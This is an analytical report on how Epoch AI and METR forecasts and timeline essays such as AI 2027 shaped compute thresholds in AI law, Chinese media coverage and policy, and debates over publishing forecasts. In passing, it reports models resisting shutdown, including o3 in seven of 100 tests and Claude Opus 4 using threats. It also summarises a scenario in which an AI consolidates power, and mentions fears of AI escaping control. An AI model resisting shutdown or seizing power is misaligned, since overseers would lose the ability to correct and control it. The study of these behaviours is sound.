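EU lawmakers expected their compute threshold for systemic risk to be revised. Recital 111 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it an initial threshold that should change with algorithms and hardware, and the Commission can amend it without a new law. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office added further compute thresholds. Under one, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is likely to count as a general-purpose model, which carries lighter duties than a systemic-risk model. Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models that were probably above that level. Another threshold determines when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office knew of no existing modification that would bring a company under the systemic-risk rules.

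The 10^25 threshold has been harder to change. Luca Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to do so. Tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Epoch AI's counts had given critics of the threshold an argument but had not led the Commission to commit to a change.

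Public evidence cannot settle whether the threshold should rise or fall, because that depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models above a fixed level of capability should fall as algorithms improve. LawAI's article cites research estimating that these improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, about 6 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve in October 2026 what 10^26 did when Biden signed his order three years earlier. If the threshold is meant to catch only the few most advanced models, it should rise with the largest training runs. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, 10^26 would have become about 10^28 over the same period. A regulator could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 new models would meet that test in 2030, but developers would not know in advance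 whether their models would qualify.

American lawmakers kept the training compute threshold at 10^26 operations as models grew. In October 2023 it covered no known model, but by the time California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, it covered Grok-3 and probably Claude Opus 4. LawAI had advised California's working group on frontier models that compute thresholds are useful if a capable body updates them regularly and lawmakers pair them with other tools. Under SB 53, a state department is to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

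The dropped cost test in SB 1047 would have taken more compute to meet as chips improved and prices fell. At Clark's prices, $100 million bought about 10^26 FLOP. If the price of compute halved, a developer would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP to spend $100 million.

### Epoch AI and METR in official reports

Compute estimates shape laws partly because developers can calculate a model's compute before training it. They cannot calculate its METR time horizon in advance, which is probably why none of the laws above uses one. Time horizons do appear in reports that advise governments.

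The most widely shared of these is the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. The first edition, in January 2025, projected that by the end of 2026 some models would use about 100 times as much training compute as the largest of 2023. Epoch AI's growth rate implies a similar increase, 97-fold over three years. Within 14 months, Grok-3 had used about nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of 2023, so early growth was on track to meet the projection.

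The second edition, in February 2026, reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. This matches METR's estimates at an 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR's January table listed Claude Opus 4.5 at more than five hours. Officials who read only the report would have seen a much shorter time than investors who saw METR's chart, but they would have been less likely to mistake it for what an AI system can do unsupervised.

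These reports use figures from Epoch AI and METR to argue that AI is advancing quickly, but the figures are harder to link to any particular national policy. Epoch AI says on its website that the British government cites its research, but does not name a document. At Bletchley, Britain defined frontier AI by capability and set no compute threshold. In December 2025 its AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. The institute applied METR's kind of measure to its own evidence, much as Anthropic used Epoch AI's index.

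Countries without a frontier laboratory have sometimes learned about compute trends partly through other governments' decisions to rely on them. Jeremie Harris, an AI security specialist, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that compute was "the best yardstick we have", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He cited Biden's order, which he said was starting to build the institutions needed to use that yardstick. The AI bill before the committee lapsed in January 2025.

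The decree that implements South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is more likely to have come from American rules than from Korean developers' own training runs, since no Korean model was known to be that large.

### What each government could have learned otherwise

The American government had the most alternatives. It could compel reports while the order was in force, its intelligence agencies could collect information, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. But the Commerce Department's detailed reporting rules, proposed in September 2024, were not final when Trump revoked Biden's order. Fortune (2026) reported that Congress approved up to $10 million in January to expand CAISI, and that a conservative think tank still considered it underfunded compared with similar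 institutes abroad.

Britain has test results but no general power to make developers report their training compute. The EU has that power under the AI Act, but it depends on what companies tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that compute rules in several jurisdictions rely on figures that developers report themselves. An outside estimate could help catch a false report only if the reported figure were far off. If a company reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's line, and Epoch AI estimated 1.8 × 10^25 from benchmarks, the regulator could not tell whether the company had lied, because a twofold difference is within the method's usual error.

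Canada and South Korea also have AI safety institutes, but they host no frontier laboratory and have less influence over foreign ones than the EU has. The formula for the value of a signal shows how much more they might gain from a public estimate than a regulator with company reports would. Errors here are measured in factors of ten, and the loss is the squared error. If a ministry with no other source typically misjudges a model's compute by a factor of ten, its expected loss is 1. An Epoch AI estimate that is typically off by a factor of 2.2 (0.34 on this scale) cuts the loss to about 0.1. A regulator that already has an honest company report, accurate to within about 12%, starts with a loss of 0.0025 and gains almost nothing from the estimate.

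A small country can rarely make a foreign developer do anything, even if it learns that the developer's model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But it can use the trend in compute to decide how many chips to buy, what to ask of its safety institute, or whether to join other countries in testing models. Rough estimates are often enough for these decisions.

### Convenience or learning

Critics argue that the thresholds reflect only what was convenient for lawmakers. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls 10^26 arbitrary and notes that efficient training can produce capable models with little compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that the EU's threshold may soon be a poor guide to risk. In *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News, the computer scientist Sara Hooker says there is "no clear scientific support" for using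 such numbers as a proxy for risk. The investor Ben Horowitz asks what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. The article wrongly describes 10^26 as a number of calculations per second, when the order meant a total.

The number's history supports much of this criticism. Anderljung and his colleagues offered it as an example and declined to recommend it, Alstott gave no source, and both chose a round power of ten. The American number remained in use after the order that first used it had ended. If officials had been learning from each new estimate, they would probably have raised or lowered the threshold.

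Defenders reply that the threshold is only a filter. LawAI's article argues that it should trigger closer scrutiny of a model, not be treated as a final judgment. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, said the threshold kept many models known to be safe out of the testing rules. A filter can do this well only if the threshold is set at roughly the right level, and finding that level took information that OpenAI had not published.

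The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are the powers of ten on either side of GPT-4's estimated training compute. If outsiders had believed that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, Alstott would probably have proposed 10^25, as several times the compute of any earlier model, and a European threshold meant to capture current models would have been lower too. Estimates of compute affected the law in that sense, but any estimate between 10^25 and 10^26 would have led to the same two thresholds. Drafters needed only the right order of magnitude, so they had little use for the precision that Epoch AI works to achieve, and could have got the rough figure from a newspaper, a colleague or someone at a laboratory.

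If the Commission amends its threshold, the amendment would be better evidence of learning than the original choice. The explanation it publishes with the amendment may show whether it used Epoch AI's counts, the reports it receives from developers, or neither.

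## Western timeline essays in Chinese media and policy

Canada and South Korea seem to have learned about compute trends partly from other governments' rules. Chinese readers have had more direct access to American forecasts, including *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which both treat China as the rival in a race. Two studies describe how Chinese media covered such essays. It is much harder to tell what Chinese officials took from them. The clearest official use of a Western forecaster's work is of Epoch AI's data, not the essays.

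### Four essays and 61 Chinese sources

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical whose last posting was in Hong Kong, studied this coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His paper, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), analysed 61 mainland sources on four essays. Two are already named. The others are *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligent AI, and *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the risks of powerful AI, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years and appear to be freely accessible in mainland China.

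| Essay | Published | Chinese articles | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | 13 | hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | 6 | hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | more than 20 | more than 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | more than 20 | more than 1 million |

The readership figures are rough. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Anyone who read three articles was probably counted three times. Duff thinks the later essays got more coverage partly because DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had made advanced AI a bigger subject in China. That is plausible, but Amodei might have attracted readers in any year because he runs a leading laboratory.

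*Situational Awareness* had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after it came out, driven by the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Chinese readers could have read the same forecast a year earlier.

About 52 of the 61 sources (85%) took no position on the essay they covered. Duff calls the coverage as a whole serious and sympathetic, but technology news accounts normally write neutral summaries, so the figure is weak evidence of whether anyone believed the forecasts. Some of the coverage was warm. AI Era, an account on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared. It called him "gentle and elegant", even though he is a prominent supporter of restricting chip exports to China and his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

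### What the summaries left out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for sources on *AI 2027* and 18% for those on *The Adolescence of Technology*. If each source covered one essay, about half of those on the other two essays mentioned it. *AI 2027* is hard to retell without China because its plot depends on a Chinese theft. Most of the risks in Amodei's essay can be listed without naming any government.

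Some translations of Amodei's essay made small changes. A Chinese headhunting firm replaced mentions of the Party with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation that omitted the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these choices without instructions from the state, since the originals are accessible and some sources discuss China openly. He adds that readers may be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. He infers this from the published texts and does not cite any editor's account of the decision.

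Many summaries left out how former OpenAI employees expected China to behave and what they wanted Washington to do about it. A Chinese engineer who followed METR and read American papers already had much of the essays' evidence about AI capabilities, but the omitted material was probably harder to find.

### The first days of *AI 2027*

An earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, covers nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025. The most prominent was an AI Era article that appeared less than a day after the scenario, first on WeChat, then on the financial site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper. AI Era removed every reference to China from the scenario. The article's timeline begins with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 and ends in December 2027, when a model is consolidating its power and people have a few months left to control their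 own future.

Several of the items say the scenario has 76 pages, when it has 71. This shared mistake suggests that the writers copied from each other, even though many of them linked to the English original. Simkin and Roychowdhury drew a similar inference from repeated misprints in physics citations.

More complete versions reached few people. A post on a programmers' site presented *AI 2027* as science fiction but kept the race, the theft and even Taiwan. It had 24 views two weeks later. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found, attributed to Google's Gemini model, had 105. A 46-minute excerpt from a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, which left out the later sections on China and on AI systems that work against their makers, had 844.

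A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had 155,480 views and was much less guarded. One user took the scenario seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate. Others called it semi-science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China. Participants also referred to Amodei, Aschenbrenner and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, so at least some already knew the Western debate and had less to learn from the new essay.

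The researchers concluded that engagement was low across the board, while Duff, who had over a year of coverage to count rather than a few days, estimates more than a million readers for the same scenario. Time explains only part of the difference, since Zhihu threads on *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views in Duff's study, not many more than the single thread had within weeks of publication. Most of the difference probably comes from WeChat accounts and news sites. The earlier researchers had no readership figures for the AI Era article, which was probably the most widely read of their nine items, and most of the others were small blogs and videos.

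### Which Chinese readers used the essays

The two studies are good evidence that the essays reached the technical public, but there is almost no evidence that they reached laboratory staff. Duff suggests that writers at outlets such as AI Era may influence important employees of Chinese AI companies, but he names nobody. Many of those employees read English and could have read the originals. Reporting on the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues wrote that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of complying with rules, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Laboratory staff may have read the essays and disagreed with them, but there is no sign that the warnings changed what the laboratories worked on.

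The Paper, which Duff classes as state media, covered *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. For *AI 2027*, it republished AI Era's summary, so its editors may not have read the scenario itself. A state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, the essay with the fewest Chinese articles about it. It is about deterrence between states, which probably interests officials more than it interests technology enthusiasts.

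Duff found no other uptake by state-affiliated organisations and recorded no use by a ministry. This is weak evidence that officials ignored the essays, because Chinese ministries publish little about how they reach decisions, and officials could have read the originals online without leaving a trace.

### Epoch AI's data in an official institute's report

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, credits Epoch AI as a source for four charts in its AI industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). One of them forecasts the electric power of the world's largest computing clusters. CAICT calculates that this power may grow by about 4.2 times a year for the next three years (90% range 3.1 to 5.3), compared with a doubling every year since 2019.

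This counts as use in a calculation because CAICT produced a new forecast instead of only reprinting a chart. The forecast looks too high. Growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies power by 74 over three years, so a 200-megawatt cluster would reach nearly 15 gigawatts. The largest plan the report mentions is OpenAI's, for data centres totalling 10 gigawatts.

Two more charts use Epoch AI's data to show the growth of training datasets and the number of training tokens per parameter. CAICT compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which had about 554 tokens per parameter, with the much larger Qwen3-Max, which had only 36. CAICT concludes that developers no longer rely only on raising this ratio to improve their models. Both figures are above DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model has the higher ratio, as with Meta's LLaMA models.

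The fourth chart shows how well 11 Chinese cloud platforms ran DeepSeek's R1 model. The text attributes these figures to CAICT's own monitoring, so the credit to Epoch AI may be left over from another chart. Counting credits would probably show one more use of Epoch AI's work than there was.

CAICT compared models using its own benchmark, on which leading Chinese models were about level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning. The report's text does not mention METR's time horizons or any of the four essays. It does cite Western safety research, including an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used threats to avoid being shut down.

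CAICT also disagrees with the central argument of *Situational Awareness*. It says scaling is unlikely to bring a qualitative change in the short term, because three Chinese models with about a trillion parameters each had not produced a leap like o1's. This is weak evidence, since parameter count is a poor measure of how much compute went into a model. CAICT may have drawn its conclusion from the models it could examine most closely.

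Other Chinese institutes follow Western data too. Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026) summarised Stanford's annual AI Index three days after its release. Slides from CCID (2025), a research institute under the same ministry as CAICT, came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. They treat artificial general intelligence as an industry and quote a market research firm's estimate that sales of large language models will grow by 79.8% a year.

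### How foreign debates can reach Chinese rules

Duff draws on Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to explain how the essays might influence policy. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, the ideology of the Party and President Xi Jinping, public and academic debate, and the bureaucracy that writes the rules. Academics, journalists and company researchers contribute much of the debate in the third layer, and they often borrow ideas from abroad.

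The rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI) are his best example. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, starting in August 2018 with a report on a project of the US Defense Department's research agency. In February 2019 a video that swapped one Chinese actress's face for another's caused an outcry. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, then had an industry alliance led by CAICT set up a committee to study the technology.

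In a May 2020 report that described American and European proposals for regulating deepfakes, Tencent's research institute suggested calling the technology "deep synthesis", which sounded less alarming. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before. The Cyberspace Administration used it in the title of its draft rules in January 2022 and finalized the rules that November.

A distinctive term makes it possible to trace the influence of Tencent's report here, but it does not show which of the rules came from abroad. China's registry of algorithms is a more direct candidate for foreign influence. An expert the regulator consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies, and the two systems publish similar information. However, a Chinese law professor had called for a registry in 2016, before New York had its directory. The most certain link in Sheehan's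 account is domestic. Advisers who worked on the rules told him that a Chinese magazine's exposé of delivery drivers' working conditions led to the provisions protecting such workers.

These cases support Duff's idea that Chinese commentators can carry foreign ideas to regulators, but they also suggest why this may not happen with timelines. Deepfakes and delivery algorithms had angered the Chinese public, and the Cyberspace Administration is unusually responsive to public anger. Forecasts of superintelligence have not caused comparable anger. It is also still early, since more than four years passed between the first state media article on deepfakes and the final rules.

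Concern about advanced AI seems to have reached the Party leadership before the essays came out, mostly through senior scientists. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) begins with Wen Gao, a computer scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leaders. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that an AI able to improve itself would be catastrophic without countermeasures. That September, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative included the same demand in October 2023, and in July 2024 a major Party document called for a system to oversee AI safety.

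The last document appeared a month after *Situational Awareness*, so the essay is unlikely to have caused it. Xue Lan, the chair of the expert committee, had co-written a 2023 paper on extreme risks with Hinton and others, so he would have found few new arguments in the essays. China launched its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* was published (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

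The Chinese word *anquan* makes influence harder to trace because it means both safety and security. An official who calls for *anquan* may be worried about losing control of AI, about hackers or about politically sensitive text. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that the word mainly meant security and control of information.

### Whether Beijing sees a near-term race

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China recognizes the importance of AGI in mid-2026 and gathers its AI research around one company. The state moved a little in that direction. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that the government is working with chip companies to allocate China's growing capacity for advanced chips. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on the country's most advanced models,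 although laboratory leaders said they had felt no pressure to stop releasing theirs openly.

Chinese leaders also strongly want to catch up with the United States. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that they were at least as worried about falling further behind as about AI safety. He quotes a saying common among Chinese policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." That attitude could sustain a race even if no Chinese leader had a date for AGI in mind.

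There is little public evidence that Beijing has organised itself around reaching AGI first. China still had several competing laboratories in 2026, and they told visitors that AGI, which they define as AI able to do human work, was one long-term goal among several. Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference emphasised openness and sharing AI with developing countries. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, reads it as rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. CAICT's report discusses AGI only briefly but gives a whole chapter to applications in farming, industry and services. It puts investment in Chinese AI companies at $3.67 billion in the first half of 2025, against $38.1 billion in the United States. Those figures probably miss much of what large technology companies and the state spend, but they are hard to reconcile with an all-out race.

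Experts disagree about timing. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while the computer scientist Andrew Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Xi devoted part of his 2026 speech to safety, and a leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". The remarks show that Xi takes the risks seriously, or at least wants to appear to, but this concern does not imply that his government expects superintelligence in 2027.

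A study of the early coverage of *AI 2027* proposed censorship as another test. If Beijing came to see AGI as an urgent matter of national security, the study predicted that it would block foreign forecasts more consistently, tighten control of domestic discussion and promote its own official message. A year later, Duff found that the essays were still accessible and that there was no coherent official line on them. This is only weak evidence against a near-term race, because Chinese censors mainly target material that could mobilise large numbers of people. A long English-language essay about computing power may not have worried them, whatever their leaders believed about AGI.

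The public evidence is more consistent with a Chinese government that wants to lead in AI and fears falling behind than with one racing to build AGI by a particular date. None of it rules out a secret AGI programme. The strongest sign of a change would be the state moving chips and researchers from competing companies into a single project, as it does in *AI 2027*. Tighter export rules for models would be a weaker sign, since Beijing could also want those for commercial reasons.

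## The dispute over publishing when readers gain unequally

A Chinese ministry's think tank used Epoch AI's data to forecast the growth of computing clusters, though Epoch AI had not compiled the data for that purpose and could not have prevented its use. Anyone who publishes an AI forecast makes it available to every kind of reader, including some who may use it to build AI faster. Critics have accused both Epoch AI and METR of doing harm in this way, and both have defended themselves.

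### Claybrough's charge against Epoch AI

In a short forum post, Jonathan Claybrough wrote that much of Epoch AI's work seemed likely to speed up AI development. He said it tells investors and policymakers that AI is enormously important to the economy and which bottlenecks to work around, and gives developers benchmarks to aim at. He added that Epoch AI seldom mentions the dangers, and that its latest podcast episode had discussed AI replacing human workers within five to ten years without hinting at any. His objection depends on his stated premise that nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe, so faster progress means more danger. He also suggested possible defences of the work, including that governments might manage AI better if they knew it was important and possibly close.

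The best evidence for the charge concerns benchmarks. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledges that OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems, and that Epoch AI had told contributors about the funding only if they asked. He has also conceded that FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training plausibly speed up AI development. But this evidence is about a private benefit to one laboratory, since other companies could see only the scores.

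The bottleneck part of the charge is most plausible for electricity companies, which know little about training runs but control the power that laboratories need. Epoch AI has worked with the Electric Power Research Institute on AI's demand for power and took part in the British government's first AI Energy Council. If a forecast persuaded a utility to build a power line two years earlier, a data centre might open earlier too. Nobody seems to have documented such a case.

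Sevilla had earlier replied, in AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), that companies already knew a lot of what Epoch AI published, so it was probably not critical to their progress. He accepted that publishing might speed up AI somewhat, weighed this against everyone being better informed, and said he was confused about how fast AI should go.

This does not answer Claybrough's worry about what investors and policymakers would learn. If laboratories already know most of the information, most of what is new goes to other people. In the same interview, Sevilla also agreed that Epoch AI might to some extent understand AI trends better than the companies do, because it looks at the overall picture while they look at the details. If so, laboratories can learn from Epoch AI too.

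*What is Epoch?* gives a better defence. Epoch AI argues that, by default, a few people working closely with AI will hold most of the information about it, while everyone else gets "a limited and delayed view". On this account, publishing is meant to benefit outsiders more than insiders. Epoch AI also calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and says it will do work that speeds up or slows down AI if the main purpose is public understanding. That explains how it chooses projects, but Claybrough's complaint was about their effects.

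Sevilla also replied to Claybrough directly, saying that Epoch AI's managers had chosen not to discuss risks publicly because they disagreed about them, because it would alienate people who doubted the risks, and because the evidence was weaker than they were comfortable writing about. He had become more sceptical of the risks and favoured slightly faster development, though he was nervous about this because his beliefs felt brittle. Part of the dispute is therefore about the pace of AI development rather than about information, since someone who wants AI a little sooner will not see a small speed-up as a harm.

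Epoch AI sometimes withholds material. Under a policy it once described, any staff member could object to a planned publication, and if colleagues could not agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. Its representative recalled three detailed discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantial change. In at least three other cases, Epoch AI had dropped a project or cut something from an article, partly to avoid drawing attention to a subject.

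### Painter's argument for METR

Chris Painter, METR's president, said on Odd Lots that he would not want Wall Street to wrongly dismiss the prospect of AI eventually automating AI research if he believed it would happen. He would rather investors knew, because he thinks humanity cannot work out what to do about automated AI research unless everyone is aware of it. He does not want one side to "selectively be in the dark" just because it might invest based on the information.

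The argument is older than METR's chart. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which Paul Christiano wrote in July 2023, claims that sharing it significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even though it may increase investment. METR began as a team at Christiano's research centre. He was willing to share even small improvements in the design of AI agents when they were hard to separate from test results, and he accepted that this would speed up AI development somewhat.

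Painter wants wide awareness because the people who most expect AI to be destabilising are now building it. Each company says it must build because another company will, and if the American companies all agreed to stop, they would still point to China. If the public and governments held the same beliefs, people with no stake in the technology would have more time to respond. He therefore expects most of the benefit to come from informing the public and governments, and accepts that investors will learn too.

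Debt worries Painter more. If companies borrow heavily to build data centres and then find that AI systems are escaping human control, their debts may push them to carry on. He sees informing investors as a separate matter and not bad in itself. In practice it is hard to separate from encouraging debt, since a chart that persuades lenders that AI will keep improving also makes them readier to lend. Lenders who also believed that a government might order a halt would charge more for the loan, but they may be hearing only part of METR's message. Tracy Alloway told Painter that METR always came up because of its charts and that she hardly ever heard its safety work mentioned.

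*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a forum post, concludes that METR's chart now does more harm than good. It argues that AI companies, investors and suppliers find the chart more useful than the public does, and that AI risk is partly a power struggle between the two sides. It objects that the most famous venture firm has cited METR's evidence as the most solid basis for investing more in AI. It also argues that many people already have a good sense of what AI can do from using it every day.

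The conclusion does not follow from the chart being more useful to one side. It depends on what each side does differently because of the chart, and a venture firm that already wanted to invest could have cited something else. People also learn from daily use what AI can do now, but much less about how quickly it is improving. The post makes a better point when it says that the public, unlike the industry, mostly cannot act on the chart.

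### Testing the argument from unequal gains

The argument against publishing begins with the claim that followers learn more than leaders. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law supports this, since it corrected an expensive mistake at Microsoft and Meta that OpenAI and Anthropic may already have found. The argument's weakest assumption is that forecasts help followers as much as published methods do. DeepMind's paper explained how to train a model, but a capability chart can only show a follower what is possible. That knowledge can matter a great deal, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) repeats the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. With AI, however, the release of a model usually reveals what is possible. DeepSeek, for example, could see what o1 did by using it.

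The next claim is that leads then shrink. This requires that followers can use what they learn, but Liang Wenfeng blamed nearly all of China's lag on compute. It also assumes that publication does not help the leaders in other ways. If a forecast attracts investment, most of the money may go to the companies already ahead. If compute grows fivefold a year and a forecast brings the leader 10% more, while its follower gets nothing extra, the lead grows by about three weeks. Critics complain both that publication helps followers and that it draws in money, but these two effects on the lead can partly offset each other.

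Even if leads shrank, it is unclear whether racing would become more dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the answer depends on how reliably the better-resourced competitor wins. Shevlane and colleagues relied on an earlier version of that work when they warned that sharing test results before a model's release could alert competitors to coming improvements. Competitors might then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety, and those who learned they were behind might cut corners to catch up. This is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a developer cutting safety testing because of a published measurement. The warning also applies mainly to unreleased models, whereas METR's chart covers public ones.

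The claim that forecasts help raise money for the AI buildout has more support, though most of it is anecdotal. *How to game the METR plot* reports a suspicion, based on many anecdotes, that the plot has influenced significant investment. A supporter quoted in Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* mentions that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had Epoch AI's graphs in a slide deck. Microsoft already knew how many chips it was buying, so he was probably using the graphs to persuade other people.

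A forecast increases investment only if it is more optimistic than investors already were, and an accurate one will sometimes disappoint them. The effect also depends on which investors respond. New loans pay for buildings directly, but buying a chip maker's existing shares gives the company no money. It only raises the share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise money later. The weakest assumption in this step is that lenders and companies would have spent much less without the forecasts. OpenAI, for example, announced its Stargate plan before METR published its chart.

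Defenders of publication argue that governments cannot act without evidence. Clark compares negotiating voluntary commitments with AI companies to making "a trade deal with a superintelligence", because the companies can assign far more people to the talks and have all the high-quality information. Public measurements help officials check the companies' claims. Sevilla told AXRP that he had "a big suspicion" that American officials used Epoch AI's data to choose the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but he did not know, and the number can be traced in the documents only as far as RAND staff.

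This step assumes that governments lack evidence, which some campaigners deny. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier development, argues that the danger has been clear enough for at least two years and that most new timeline estimates should not change what anybody does. Others reply that most people who might make the important decisions do not yet share that view. Both sides have some evidence. Vice President Vance knew about *AI 2027*, but policy did not visibly change. The European Commission had Epoch AI's counts but did not commit to changing its threshold.

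Investors can also act within seconds, while laws take years, so the industry may use a forecast long before any government does. This is a better reason to worry about publication than differences in how much readers learn, though withholding the forecast would not make governments act faster.

### Practice since 2023

Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers promptly tell each other about serious alignment problems, meaning models that do not behave as intended, and report when a model passes certain thresholds of dangerous capability. The thresholds could be high, so that a report revealed little, and developers would wait until deployment to share further details.

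By 2026 companies were publishing much more than that, including Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview and figures on how much research AI was doing inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Jie Tang's promise to match Mythos suggests that competitors do treat such results as targets, but it is not evidence that they cut corners on safety.

Evaluators, meanwhile, have had to become better at keeping secrets. METR has explained how it protects confidential information and has helped launch an AI Evaluator Forum, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In June 2025 Epoch AI was considering testing models before their release, but worried that non-disclosure agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

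Some safety proposals require developers to share more. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The others would have to hear about the discovery in order to pause, and they would also learn from it how far ahead the discoverer is.

### Who would lose information

Delaying METR's chart by six months to reduce the harm would deprive frontier laboratories and followers of very little information, because both can test their own models at any time and pay to test a rival's on the day of release. If horizons double every four months, a chart that is six months out of date understates the best model's horizon by a factor of about 2.8. Specialists could correct for this by extending the trend, but a journalist or member of parliament might mistake the old figure for the current one.

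Delaying publication until a model is deployed seems less harmful, since it protects a company's plans and usually makes the public wait only weeks. But some models are never released, and others are used inside the company for months before release. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic in 2026. If automated AI research begins, it will probably begin with models like these, and a rule against publishing before deployment would hide them from everyone outside the company except the people it chose to tell.

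Someone would have to choose who receives restricted briefings. Frontier laboratories would almost certainly be included, since evaluators need access to their models. Open Philanthropy describes a network of government AI safety institutes, set up at the 2024 Seoul summit, whose members committed to share information about evaluations. A country without an institute would have no obvious place in that network. Ministers could not quote a confidential briefing in parliament, and their opponents could not check it.

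Briefings would not keep investors out either. Epoch AI already sells consultations to investment firms, at prices meant to match those of industry consultants. If free publication ended, funds that could pay would still be informed and would gain an advantage over those that could not. Hirshleifer's argument implies that the paying funds would then have more reason to buy the information early and trade on it.

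If forecasts were shared only privately, critics would be the hardest readers to replace. Witkin, ErnestScribbler and Fithian could examine METR's estimates closely because METR had published so much about them. An official who received the estimates in a private briefing might never hear objections like theirs. Restricted access can also damage trust. Epoch AI says that OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models.

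Publishers could also release less precise figures. The formula for the value of a signal shows who would lose. The table uses the same invented readers as before, plus a member of the public who knows very little, and cuts the forecast's precision from 4 to 1.

| Reader | Own precision | Gain from precise forecast | Gain from coarse forecast | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | 16 | 0.0125 | 0.0037 | 71% |
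| Follower | 4 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Investor | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Member of the public | 0.25 | 3.76 | 3.2 | 15% |

Of the three remedies, this one does least to shut out badly informed readers. They lose the most in absolute terms but keep most of their gain, while followers lose more than half of theirs. The remedy would still barely affect a laboratory, which had gained almost nothing. It would also make the figures less useful to regulators and critics. A regulator who knows only that a model used roughly 10^25 FLOP cannot tell whether it is above or below the European legal threshold, and a critic who sees only rounded results cannot repeat the analysis.

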